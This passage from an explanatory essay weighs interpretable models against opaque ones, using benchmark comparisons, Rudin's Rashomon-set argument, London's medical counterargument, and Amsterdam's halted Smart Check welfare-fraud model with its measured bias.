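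None of the 33 methods was an additive model, so the benchmark does not show what a bank would lose by choosing a readable model that is better than logistic regression. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with feature pairs against about 30 other methods on 300 datasets from many fields, and it ranked in the top third. The researchers also removed connected regions from 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed regions, much as a bank might start lending to a new kind of customer. The additive model lost less accuracy than the boosted-tree program LightGBM. But it used every pair of features, and a version without pairs did worse. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, matched the boosted-tree program XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on another.

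Other comparisons give the pretrained models a larger lead. *TabTune* (2025) reports a lead of 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy over boosted trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053, and pretrained models led on the smaller datasets. The best results came from combining different kinds of model, and nobody could read such a combination as a single formula.

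The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. A good additive model is usually almost as accurate as boosted trees on tabular data, but the most accurate methods are opaque and have a small advantage.

### Why a good simple model often exists

Rudin attributes the close results to model multiplicity. The set of models nearly as accurate as the best one is called the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. For example, a version of Ana's scorer without the joint bonus makes the same eight decisions.

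The set tends to be large when luck affects the outcome. Whether people repay depends partly on later illness or divorce, which no feature records, so very different models reach the same ceiling. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model is right about 80 per cent of 1,000 test applicants, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx1.3\text{ percentage points}$$

A bank could hardly tell that model from one that is right 79 per cent of the time. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect simple models, not as proof that one exists for every task. Even when one exists, finding it can take a lot of computation and expertise.

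### When accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should value tested accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Experience and trials justified these treatments, while some treatments with plausible explanations turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, if one program finds the most tumours, a hospital that rejects it because nobody can read it fails its patients.

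London's argument is convincing when the tests measure the right outcome where doctors will use the program. The health-care algorithm that overlooked sick Black patients predicted its target, cost, quite accurately. Rudin describes a network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine but nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a network could fail at a hospital with different equipment. The argument also transfers poorly to lending. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't test its refusals the way a trial tests a drug. Patients also want the same thing as their doctors, whereas Ana needs grounds to dispute the bank's decision.

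Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a typical head or throat. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, which may differ from a person's.

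Leonelli thinks the choice Rudin describes is no longer available in many fields where language models are used, because a decision tree can't replace a system that reads documents. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from the documents and a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of how facts change probabilities, to do the reasoning. In Ana's case, the language model could read her contract and record that she has a permanent job, and a readable scorer could then decide. Leonelli calls translating text into recorded facts the most uncertain part of the design.

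### Trade secrets and gaming

A company can't easily charge for each prediction if its model is three rules that fit on a card. Rudin thinks this gives companies a reason to make secret models complicated, since competitors could copy a simple one. One suggested remedy is to pay developers a lump sum and publish the model.

Rudin responds to the fear that people will game readable models by arguing that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so people who raise their credit score should also become better borrowers. This argument fails for features that people can fake, and it is weakest for fraud detection, where fraudsters want to look like everyone else.

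### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried using a readable model to screen welfare applications. Ordinarily, a caseworker decides which applications look suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

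Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, which the city trained on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop age and use fewer features, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council wrote that an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

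The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
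| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the second measure, by which non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. By the last measure, however, the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

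The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. In tests, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents.

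In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had not corrected the bias it had measured in their decisions.

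The entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as no longer in use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the old process did.

### What readability contributed

The record supports the claim that a readable model can be unfair, at least by the city's own measure. The first test is better evidence for this than the pilot. If, to use invented numbers, the pilot had wrongly flagged 100 women and 82 men out of equal groups, the gap would be 22 per cent, but chance alone would produce one at least that large nearly one time in five. If it had wrongly flagged four times as many of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

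There is much less evidence that readability helped people discover the bias. The city and the journalists found it by comparing outcomes between groups, which they could have done with an opaque model. None of the 15 curves was for gender or nationality, and the curves did not show how the other features were distributed among men, women and migrants. They also did not establish why the bias reversed in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people, since over half of the training cases had deserved investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. It could not explain the new direction of the bias.

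The city's openness helped more. It shared its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals, as Lighthouse Reports describes in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The council could object to the use of age as a feature because the city had shown it the list of features, and a city with an opaque model could also share such a list.

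### A duty to try the simple model first

Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A company could escape this ban by showing a tiny advantage, such as CatBoost's lead of 0.004 over logistic regression on 750 cases. The other law would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It is less strict but probably more useful, because regulators and customers could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability. Under this law, Ana's bank would have to publish the scorer's results next to the neural network's and explain what applicants gain from a model they can't read.

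Neither law would have affected Smart Check, because Amsterdam had already chosen a readable model. The project still needed the city's comparison of outcomes between groups, and someone with the authority to stop it when the results were bad.
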